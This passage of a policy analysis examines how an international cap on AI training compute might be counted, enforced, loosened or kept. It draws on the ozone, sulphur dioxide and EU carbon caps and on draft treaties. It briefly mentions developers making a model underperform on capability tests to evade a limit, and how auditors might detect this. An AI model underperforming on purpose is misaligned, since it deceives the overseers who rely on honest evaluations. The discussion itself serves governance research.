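Aguirre gives the most explicit rules for counting a model's training compute. An operation counts if changing its result could have changed the model. When inspectors are unsure whether it could have, they should count it. The count includes preparing data, the main training run and all later training. If the model learned from a larger one, the count also includes everything that went into the larger model. Inspectors stop tracing back where a person made a significant change to the material, and they ignore trial models that the developer discarded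 on human judgment.

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on such rules when the cap is 10^27 FLOP.

| Step | FLOP | Running total | Counts under Aguirre's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Later training | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Producing synthetic data | 1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training the model that produced the data | 4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes |
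| Trial models discarded by researchers | 3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | No |

Under Aguirre's counting rules, the developer has exceeded the cap by 30%. It would be 10% below the cap if inspectors left out the model that generated the data, and 40% below if they counted only the main run. Counting only the main run would let the developer make everything in the table about 1.7 times larger without exceeding the cap. Governments could therefore effectively raise the cap by agreeing on a narrower definition, without voting to change the number.

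Aguirre's rules would also make companies reach the cap sooner than if each training run were counted separately, because a model inherits the compute total of any model it learned from. Suppose a company's first model uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and each successor learns from the one before and adds 2 × 10^26. The fourth model would reach the cap, although no single training run came close to it. The company would have a strong reason to ask for a narrower rule.

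Some of the rules for counting compute would be hard to apply. AI models now write much of the code that developers use to train new models, and a change in that code could change the result. Read literally, the rule would add the coding model's training compute to the new model's total unless a person had significantly revised the code, and Aguirre doesn't define "significant". The exemption for discarded trials covers only those that people rejected, so when an AI system chooses which version to keep, the rejected versions would seem to count. Inspectors can measure operations fairly well, but they would struggle to establish who made a decision and why.

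Simpler rules would cause fewer arguments but leave more compute uncounted. If only the main training run counted, developers could shift work into later training, where OpenAI's o3 got most of its advantage over GPT-4o. Aguirre's broad definition counts that work, so it is probably better to keep it and have the parties settle doubtful cases in advance.

### When others tolerate small breaches

Small breaches can raise the cap in practice without a formal change. If the other members overlook a run 15% above the cap, the next developer may treat the higher figure as the real limit and go slightly beyond it. Five successive increases of 15% would double the working cap while the number in the treaty stayed the same. Even a single 15% breach would give its developer a lead of four to seven weeks if methods improve three- to sixfold a year. That is about as long as the delay that Amodei called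 "very substantial".

The history of the cruisers only partly supports this view. Japan and Italy exceeded the limit and nobody stopped them, but not every navy did the same. Hall finds that Britain and the United States fought the Second World War with ships whose sizes and guns matched the treaty limits. Small breaches would also increase compute too slowly for a developer that wanted training runs five times larger every year. The greater danger may be that governments that have ignored several minor violations find it awkward to object to a major one.

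An open procedure for disputes could limit the problem by making questions routine. If the parties had to explain the count for every run near the cap, a government could query a rival's figures without accusing it of breaking international law. According to Navy General Board, reluctance to make that accusation deterred governments in the 1930s. The parties could also rule on doubtful items before training began and apply each ruling to everyone. No procedure would make a government press a complaint if it cared more about the offender's goodwill, as Britain probably did with Italy, and officials might approve lenient interpretations of the rules to keep a powerful member content. But published rulings would show all the parties how much the rulings had changed the count, whereas American intelligence was still estimating the weight of Japan's cruisers in 1942.

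## Which ceilings held after they began to bind, and why?

Three limits on pollution are the best evidence that governments don't always raise a ceiling once it binds. An international treaty ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A 1990 American law halved sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The European Union has been lowering its cap on greenhouse gases from power plants and factories since 2013, though it is now preparing to slow the reductions.

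### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of these chemicals each country may produce and consume. Some do more damage than others, so the treaty weights each by its ozone-depleting potential, the harm a tonne does compared with a tonne of the common refrigerant CFC-11:

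calculated level = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential).

The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. The original text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), made the 50% cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place.

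Tightening the limits further was easier. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the limit on any chemical it already covers. They must receive the proposal six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can decide. At first that majority also had to represent half of total consumption. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this second requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under a rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

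The parties used this procedure almost immediately. In London on 29 June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. The change took effect on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). In November 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996. Adding new chemicals to the treaty was slower because it required an amendment that governments had to ratify. The London amendment came into force in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

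Exemptions relieved some of the pressure. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a country could exceed its 50% production limit by up to 15% of its 1986 output, to supply developing countries or to let producers merge their factories across borders. After the general ban on CFCs, the parties still allowed them for asthma inhalers. They also let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, on crops for which nothing else worked. In 2005, the American exemption for methyl bromide was about 37% of the country's 1991 consumption. By 2016, it had fallen to about 1%.

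The Montreal Protocol has no common enforcer, and a party may leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, yet nobody has left. A major reason is that complying turned out to be cheap, since chemical companies found replacements for most uses of CFCs within a few years. There were also few producers to persuade. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Members penalized countries outside the treaty by ending CFC imports from them in 1990 and later ending exports to them. They also set up a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs.

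Russia's case shows that whether a ceiling holds depends heavily on what a country must give up to comply. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not end CFC production on time. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol kept the limit, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and found donors to pay for closing its factories, which stopped production in 2000. In the same period, the parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe loosened Russia's flank limits. Governments could pay Russia to stop making CFCs, but no comparable payment would have replaced the armoured vehicles it wanted for a war.

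The adjustment procedure made the ozone limits tighten years sooner than they otherwise would have, but it probably didn't determine whether they tightened or loosened. The parties tightened them because replacements were becoming available and the scientific findings were becoming more worrying. Members of a compute treaty with the same procedure could raise the cap just as quickly if most of them wanted to.

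### The American sulphur dioxide cap

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped these emissions through allowances, each of which let a plant emit one ton. The government issued a fixed number every year, mostly free to existing plants, which could sell or save any they didn't need. The cap covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all fossil-fuel plants from 2000. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants emitted in 1980.

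Plants had to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously. For each ton not covered by an allowance, a plant automatically owed $2,000, an amount that rose with inflation, and had to give up an allowance the following year. In the late 1990s an allowance usually cost between $100 and $200. By the formula applied earlier to secret training runs, a 7% chance of detection would deter a plant that could save $150 a ton by cheating. The monitors made detection close to certain, and almost every plant complied.

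Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007 and 5.1 million in 2010. In the early 2000s plants lawfully emitted more than each year's new allowances permitted by using allowances they had saved. Allowances cost much less than expected. Most forecasts from around 1990 put the price at several hundred dollars, but allowances sold for less than $70 at the government's 1996 auction.

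The sulphur dioxide cap held partly through luck. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes a substantial part of the savings to the earlier deregulation of American railways. Cheaper freight let power plants in the Midwest burn low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which cut their emissions without expensive equipment. The trading system helped by letting each plant choose the cheapest method. The coal is probably why utilities put so little pressure on Congress to raise the cap, but they obeyed it because of the monitors and fines.

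The cap is also an exception to the pattern in which governments raise domestic ceilings and leave international ones. Only an act of Congress could change it, as with the debt limit, but Congress could keep it unchanged without risking a default. Many utilities also owned allowances that would have lost value if Congress had issued more.

The market for allowances eventually collapsed, though the cap was never raised. In 2005 regulators adopted a stricter rule for eastern states, and the price of an allowance briefly reached about $1,600. A court rejected the rule in 2008, and its replacement made the old allowances almost worthless, at less than a dollar each by 2012. Schmalensee and Stavins treat this as proof that a government can take away the property it creates. The outcome was better for the ceiling itself, because stricter limits had made it irrelevant.

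### The European Union's falling cap

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, uses the same method for greenhouse gases from power plants, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. It covers about 40% of the EU's emissions, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, and companies get 43% of their allowances free. The cap falls each year by a share of a fixed historical baseline:

next year's cap = this year's cap − (rate of decline × baseline).

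The baseline doesn't change, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes every year until lawmakers change the rate. They first raised it from 1.74% to 2.2%, as Enerdata's *EU Parliament approves EU ETS reform* reports, and then nearly doubled it in a 2023 reform.

| Period | Rate in current law | Rate the Commission proposed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2020 | 1.74% | – |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2.2% | – |
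| 2024 to 2027 | 4.3% | no change |
| 2028 to 2030 | 4.4% | no change |
| 2031 to 2035 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 4.4% | 1.7%, or 2.7% without foreign credits |

This is the closest of the three cases to a headroom cap. The 2008 recession left companies with far more allowances than they needed, so the cap hardly constrained them for about a decade. Governments used that time to make it stricter. The price of an allowance then rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, and was still about €85 in September 2026, as Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme* (2026) reports. Emissions in the covered sectors have halved since 2005. The cap therefore held through several years of high prices, including the energy crisis that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

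Part of the tightening came from a reserve that has adjusted the supply of allowances since 2019. When more than 833 million are in circulation, the EU moves some from its auctions into the reserve. When fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million. So far the reserve has mainly absorbed a surplus. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports that about 190 million allowances will enter the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. Since 2023, allowances in the reserve above 400 million have automatically become invalid, which has eliminated more than 3 billion.

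Other rules release extra allowances when the price spikes, which lets lawmakers answer complaints without abandoning the cap. If the price stays above 2.4 times its average of the previous two years for more than six months, the EU releases 75 million allowances. A separate market for heating and road fuels, due to start in 2028, will release 40 million when the price exceeds €45.

#### What the 2026 review would loosen

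By 2026 some governments wanted more than temporary relief. Italy had called for suspending the system, and ten countries, including Italy, Poland and Hungary, described it as an "existential risk" to important industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others wanted to strengthen it.

On 17 July the European Commission proposed the slower rates of decline in the table. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. The proposal would also extend free allowances and cut the rate at which the reserve absorbs a surplus from 24% to 12%.

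Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that the slower decline would add 1.6 billion allowances, or 45%, to the 3.5 billion planned for 2031 to 2040. The cap would come close to zero in 2048 instead of 2039. It would still fall by more than 60% during the 2030s, but companies could also use allowances left over from earlier years. Counting these and everything in the reserve, Graichen and colleagues put the maximum supply at 7.3 billion, about 35% more than emissions on a path to the EU's 2040 target. The actual supply would be lower because the reserve would not release everything it holds.

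Some of the loosening depends on reductions that may not happen. The Commission would sell 250 million extra allowances and use the money to pay for permanently removing the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Its own modelling puts the cost of direct air capture at €251 to €518 a tonne, several times the September price of an allowance. Graichen and colleagues point out that the extra allowances are certain while the removals are not. The slower decline after 2035 also depends on the EU being able to buy up to 260 million good-quality credits for reductions abroad, but under the proposal the cap would fall faster if such credits weren't available.

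Lawmakers have already agreed to loosen the reserve. The Commission wanted to stop cancelling allowances, but Parliament's environment committee preferred raising the threshold for cancellation from 400 million to 650 million, according to MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026). Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that Parliament approved a final figure of 700 million on 24 November, by 403 votes to 78 with 146 abstentions. The larger reform was still under negotiation that month. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise meant to protect industry from rising costs.

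The proposal keeps the EU cap's rate of decline unchanged until 2030 and relaxes it after that. Anthropic did something similar when it kept the safety commitment it had met and rewrote the harder ones before they applied. But the EU's cap has not failed, since even with the new rates it would permit far less in 2040 than it does today.

This case is better evidence about substitutes than the others, because political pressure changed while the system's design and enforcers stayed much the same. Power companies could switch from coal to gas and then to renewables, partly with government subsidies. Steel and chemical producers have fewer affordable options, and their complaints grew as the cap tightened. Graichen and colleagues expect the allowance price to depend less on fuel switching from the mid-2030s and more on the cost of capturing and storing carbon. Even a well-designed cap backed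 by strong courts may therefore come under pressure when the next reductions are expensive.

The EU has strong means of enforcing its emissions cap. Companies that emit more than their allowances cover must pay at least €100 a tonne and still hand over the missing allowances. Member states can't easily opt out without leaving the EU and losing its many other benefits. Since the start of 2026 the EU has also been phasing in a charge on some carbon-intensive imports, so that factories abroad don't gain from weaker rules.

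### Which of these conditions would a compute cap share?

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Sulphur dioxide cap | EU emissions cap | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute that avoids the harm | Yes, for most uses | Yes | Mainly in electricity | No |
| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Common enforcer | No | US government | EU and national authorities | No |
| Trade penalty for outsiders | Yes | Not needed | On some imports | Possible, by withholding chips |
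| Large military value | No | No | No | Yes |

The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of CFCs was. Members of a compute agreement could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, much as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade in CFCs. This would work best against countries that can't make advanced chips themselves. It would work less well against China, where Huawei makes some, and worse still against the United States, whose companies design most of them. As the leader in AI, the United States is also the country most likely to want a higher cap.

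Chipmakers would also have different interests from DuPont, which could make money from replacements for CFCs. A compute cap would give Nvidia no new product to sell. But it wouldn't necessarily cost Nvidia much, because a limit on single training runs would leave companies free to buy chips for experiments and serving customers.

The ozone treaty shows that a limit can last without a common enforcer. But its trade penalties were modest, and they worked because little was at stake for any government. Armed forces used halons, one group of ozone-depleting chemicals, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and could keep using recycled stocks after production ended. A few tonnes of an old chemical gave no country a decisive advantage. If a government believed that a larger model would give it one, losing some trade would probably not deter it. Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol suggests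 that a treaty without a strong enforcer can lose a member even when much less is at stake.

A compute cap also could not use most of the devices that relieved pressure on the three pollution limits. Pollution damage depends mainly on total emissions, so a small exemption does little harm, and a plant can emit more this year if it or another plant emits less at another time. A cap on single training runs exists because one very large run might be dangerous. If governments let a developer save unused compute, buy another developer's share or get an exemption for a valuable medical project, they would be permitting the kind of run they meant to prevent.

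### Are better algorithms a cheap substitute?

Better algorithms would ease some of the pressure on the cap, but mostly by defeating its purpose. A good substitute provides what people want from a product without the harm, as a new coolant keeps food cold without damaging the ozone layer. If governments cap compute because very capable models are dangerous, a method that produces the same capability with a tenth of the compute also produces the same danger.

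For developers, better methods are also an imperfect substitute for more compute. A factory with a good replacement for CFCs no longer needs CFCs, but a developer with better methods still gains from a larger training run and may still want the cap raised.

Some supporters of a cap mainly want to slow progress so that governments and researchers have time to prepare. For them, better algorithms are less of a problem, and might even help the cap survive by relieving pressure on it. But the cap would then last longer partly because it delays dangerous models less.

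The nearest equivalent of low-sulphur coal would be a reliable way to make large models safe. It would remove the harm rather than cause it in another way. It would also weaken the case for keeping the cap, and governments could then reasonably raise it.

The ozone treaty's parties faced a milder version of the problem with algorithms. Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer much less but still harm it. Because the treaty weighted chemicals by their harm, the parties could limit HCFCs as well, and they then tightened that limit through the adjustment procedure. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 they cut one part of the HCFC allowance from 3.1% of a country's 1989 CFC consumption to 2.8%. They later set dates for ending HCFC production. A compute agreement could try something similar by limiting effective compute.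 That would be harder because researchers' estimates of how fast training methods improve are still far apart, while chemists can measure how much ozone a chemical destroys and agree on a figure that stays roughly the same for decades.

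## What could keep the cap from simply being raised?

Compute has no cheap and harmless substitute, so a compute cap would have to rely more on its own rules than the ozone treaty did. Negotiators can choose who may change the cap, what happens if nobody acts, how a member may leave, and how many chips members may accumulate while training is still far below the cap. These rules guard against different failures. A government that is willing to leave can escape a strict voting rule, and even harsh penalties for leaving do not stop two governments that both want a higher cap from agreeing to raise it.

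### Voting rules

Scher and colleagues attach a full draft agreement to their proposal, and its procedures would work as well for a high cap as for their own limit of 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, runs the agreement. Under Article III, the council can make new decisions only if both countries agree. Article IV lets a technical body change the training thresholds, but either country can veto the change. Under Article XIV, amendments to the agreement itself take effect as soon as the council agrees, without a vote by the other parties.

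When the cap binds, neither country could raise it alone, but the two could quickly raise it together. Scher and colleagues expect the need for consensus to protect the thresholds from short-term pressure. It would do so while only the leading country has reached the cap, but once both have reached it, no other party has a say in whether to raise it.

An emergency exception in Article III lets the technical body's Director-General change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The exception allows changes in either direction. It is presumably meant for lowering the cap after someone discovers a much more efficient training method, but a Director-General could also use it to raise the cap because a country outside the agreement was catching up.

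*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has very different voting rules.

| Decision | Draft with a two-country council | Draft with a 15-country council |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training threshold | Both countries | Majority of members present and voting, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
| Change it in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
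| Allow a particular use above the threshold | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amend the main text | Both countries | Every party to the treaty |
| Withdraw | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The larger council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. It can meet with ten members present, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap, even if the United States and China opposed it. Allowing a single medical model above the limit takes a two-thirds vote, so an exemption is harder to get than a higher limit for everyone.

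Neither draft makes lowering the cap easier than raising it, except perhaps in an emergency. If an increase needed both governments' approval but either one could demand a cut, the follower would have too much power. It could set the cap just above its own largest run and wipe out the leader's advantage. A safer version would let an independent technical body lower the cap by up to two-thirds a year, which would roughly offset progress in training methods at the slowest estimated rate. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is a partial precedent, since it let a majority tighten limits for everyone.

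Governments could also require some of the other members to approve any increase. This is the only voting rule that addresses a joint decision by the United States and China to raise the cap. The rule would probably make them explain their decision in public, but because they make most of the world's frontier models, they could replace the treaty.

### A cap that falls unless governments renew it

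*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Miotti expects the limit to fall, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. But the parties have to decide to lower it, and if they can't, the limit stays where it is while the models it permits become more capable.

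Negotiators could make the cap fall by default. Suppose a cap of 10^28 FLOP fell to a third of its level each year unless both governments voted to keep it. Without a vote, it would be 3.3 × 10^27 after one year, 1.1 × 10^27 after two and 3.7 × 10^26 after three. A government that wanted to raise the cap tenfold would first have to persuade the other to keep it at its current level. Officials who wanted a low cap could get it by doing nothing, which is usually easier than winning a vote.

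A falling cap also binds sooner. If the largest training run starts at a tenth of the cap and grows fivefold a year, it reaches a fixed cap in about 17 months. If the cap also falls to a third of its level each year, the run reaches it in about ten months (ln 10 / ln 15 years). Governments attracted by the headroom may not want to give up so much of it.

Renewal could easily become routine. Congress has never let the debt limit force a default, and European lawmakers are preparing to slow their emissions cap before the steepest cuts arrive. Each year the scheduled cut in compute would look more drastic compared with what developers wanted, and after two or three renewals nobody would expect the cut to happen. Violations would also become harder to detect as the cap fell, so a schedule would need a floor.

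### Conditions for raising the cap

A treaty could instead specify in advance what would justify a higher limit, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. A developer that wanted a larger run would then have to show that something had changed, which addresses the risk that governments raise the cap merely because it has become inconvenient. Finke examined the main arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined a measure of success that would end the restrictions. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

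Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here from most to least important:

- Accuracy: whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
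- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's ratings, with the most accurate conditions first.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
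| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to expire would spend the years before then preparing for much larger runs, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. If the cap could be raised only after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it would have a reason to cause an incident. A lack of incidents would also provide little evidence about larger models, because the cap would have prevented anyone from building them.

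Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that scores high for accuracy, but it is hard to write a test for. Finke describes an AI system whose testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying, and failing, to find one method that would draw harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have raised the cap based on a safeguard that didn't work.

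Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. This is the right kind of evidence, but once training reaches the cap, two governments could disagree about whether the same research was enough.

Finke recommends that governments agree on the cap first and the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, which would then need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement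 might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

This schedule might help a cap survive for a while. On the fivefold growth trend, the largest run of December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A cap of 10^28 FLOP agreed that month would start to bind about five months later, in May 2027, and the five years would end in December 2031. A government that was tired of the cap in 2030 might wait for the end date instead of breaking a treaty.

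But a serious weakness of Finke's plan is that the agreement can end if the parties disagree. A government that wanted larger models could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and be free of the cap without withdrawing or breaking any rule. Negotiators could fix this by keeping the cap in force until the parties approve conditions for raising it. A party that wanted to keep the cap could then do so by rejecting every condition, however, so the country that expected to reach the cap first would be more reluctant to sign.

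### Notice and agreed responses

A notice period gives the remaining members time to respond and the departing government time to reconsider. The table shows how much the largest training run developers want would grow during notice periods of different lengths, assuming fivefold growth a year.

| Notice | Source of the figure | Growth during notice | Size of the largest runs, relative to the cap, when notice must begin to end on the day the cap binds |
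|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Finke's recommendation | 1.7 times | 58% |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues' draft | 5 times | 20% |
| 24 months | The 1922 naval treaty | 25 times | 4% |

As the last column shows, a government that expects to reach the cap can give notice while its training runs are still well below it and be out of the agreement by the time they get there. A longer notice period doesn't solve this problem, but negotiators could prevent it by starting the notice period only after a member's runs have reached the cap, or by banning withdrawal for a few years, as the Paris climate agreement did for its first three.

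Finke's four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010. A government that believed an outsider was about to overtake it probably wouldn't respect even a two-year notice period. A longer period would be more useful against a government that merely wanted larger models, since voters or a new administration might change its mind in the meantime.

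Notice of withdrawal is more effective if members have already agreed how they will respond. Otherwise each waits to see whether the others will act. The remaining members could stop selling the departing country chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off its access to their data centres, and keep the cap among themselves. The naval escalator clause did the opposite, loosening the limits for everyone when one country refused to comply.

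Scher and colleagues' Article XV goes much further. During the 12 months, a departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort. A smaller country might take this threat seriously, but neither the United States nor China is likely to believe that the other would bomb its data centres over a training run, and neither is likely to surrender the equipment voluntarily. Scher and colleagues point out that even North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

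### Limits on the chips themselves

A cap on training runs lets companies keep building data centres. By the time training reaches the cap, they may own everything they need for a run ten times larger, with only the rule preventing it. Companies would use the data centres for other work in the meantime, avoiding the expense of leaving them empty, and could pause that work for a few months to do the larger run. If chips were limited too, a government would gain less, and more slowly, from leaving the agreement or having the cap raised.

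Negotiators could work out the largest permitted site from the shortest time T in which they want it to be able to complete a run at the cap:

N = C / (s × u × T),

where N is the number of chips, C the cap in FLOP, s the operations each chip performs per second, and u the share of that speed a developer achieves. For a cap of 10^28 FLOP and a T of one year, the limit is about 800,000 H100 chips, slightly more than the estimated capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site in September 2026. A forbidden run ten times the size of the cap would take that site ten years.

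A developer could get around this by linking sites. Twelve sites would finish the same run in ten months if the connections between them were fast enough. The 15-country draft would let inspectors restrict the speed of connections between chips, partly to help them distinguish training from serving customers. It would also restrict research into training across many locations.

Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Their Article VI would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Factories could replace old chips and expand modestly, but no country could stockpile enough to race ahead as soon as it left the agreement.

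These limits would cost companies money from the start, because the same chips run experiments and serve customers. That would remove much of what makes a headroom cap easy to accept. The limits would also have to count computing power rather than chips, or companies would get around them by buying faster chips. One compromise would be to leave total capacity alone at first and limit production only once the largest runs reached, say, a third of the cap. If training compute were growing fivefold a year, that would be about eight months before the cap binds, too late to do much about data centres already under construction.

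### Chips that need permission from several governments

Physical controls on computer hardware could make it difficult for a country to exceed the cap alone. Scher and colleagues mention several options, although their draft requires none of them. Factories could fit every new AI chip with a lock that stops it working unless several governments regularly renew its licence. The United States and China could install switches in their large clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew.

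With shared licences, the leader would gain little by withdrawing when the cap binds, because its rival could refuse to renew them and the leader's chips would stop working. This would also deter a government from openly breaking the cap while remaining a member. Shared licences would not prevent a joint increase, since both governments could approve a larger run.

A country that accepts such a lock gives a rival power over much of its economy. China could threaten to withhold approval during a dispute about Taiwan, and American hospitals and banks might lose AI services that had nothing to do with the cap. An attacker who stole the keys could also cut off those services. A narrower lock would require joint permission only when a very large number of chips work together. That would be much easier to accept, but the chips would have to detect a forbidden run even when its owner had split it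 into jobs that look harmless.

Chip locks may also arrive too late, because a cap of 10^28 FLOP could bind well before they are in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that can resist secret tampering by a capable government, and they saw little progress in the year after the estimate appeared. They think governments could fit locks to existing chips within one or two years if they had already located the chips.

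### A second limit

Even if governments never change the cap, better training methods let developers build more capable models under it. A second limit could restrain that progress and would stay in place if governments raised the compute cap. The obvious choice is a limit based on capability itself. Finke suggests limits on systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out serious cyberattacks or do a large share of the world's intellectual work.

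In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains why it nevertheless chose to limit compute rather than capabilities. Developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but they learn what a model can do only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible. A capability limit also gives a company a reason to make its model do badly on tests. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and reviewing how the company developed it (*How to pace the US frontier*).

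A developer can track pretraining loss during a run and stop before crossing a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects major new capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

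In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would break a rule against going below 0.70, although it is no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, as long as both companies used the same secret test passages.

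A loss limit could still bind at an unexpected time. Loss would take about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI before February 2026, but less than seven weeks at the later rate. Loss also doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds later in training. Kaplan supports cooperation on shared measures but thinks a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

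#### The share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish totals that an independent auditor had checked. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research. The paper proposes a maximum of 15%, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses.

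This would cover the experiments that a cap on single runs leaves free. But a limit on a share allows more research every year as the total grows. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI found for Anthropic's spending, its research compute would return to its original level after

ln(64 / 15) / ln 4 = 1.05 years.

Larsen and Dean also roughly estimate that the policy would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider this too short and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. For the policy to work as a backstop to a compute cap, the share would have to fall as total compute grew.

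Companies would also argue about what counts as capability research. AI Futures Project's version would avoid some of these disputes by requiring a company to use 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be giving the results to its competitors. The proposal also bans a workaround in which the company asks a friendly customer to generate training data and then buys it back.

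Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI, with outside evaluators checking the figures. If companies had been publishing these figures for a few years, it would be easier to introduce a second limit alongside the compute cap. The second limit would also give governments something else to trade, and they might relax one limit to keep the other.

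### Too hard to raise, or too easy?

Most of these devices keep the cap in place by making change difficult or exit painful, and a government can see this before it signs. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that it will one day badly want to be free of the cap, and that being unable to leave would then cost it S. If that day never comes, the agreement is worth V. It signs if

(1 − q) × V > q × S, or q < V / (V + S).

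With V = 6 and S = 2, a government would sign even if it thought there was a 70% chance it would regret signing. If strict rules and the loss of its chips raised S to 18, it would sign only if it put that chance below 25%. The country that expects to reach the cap first would probably put the chance much higher.

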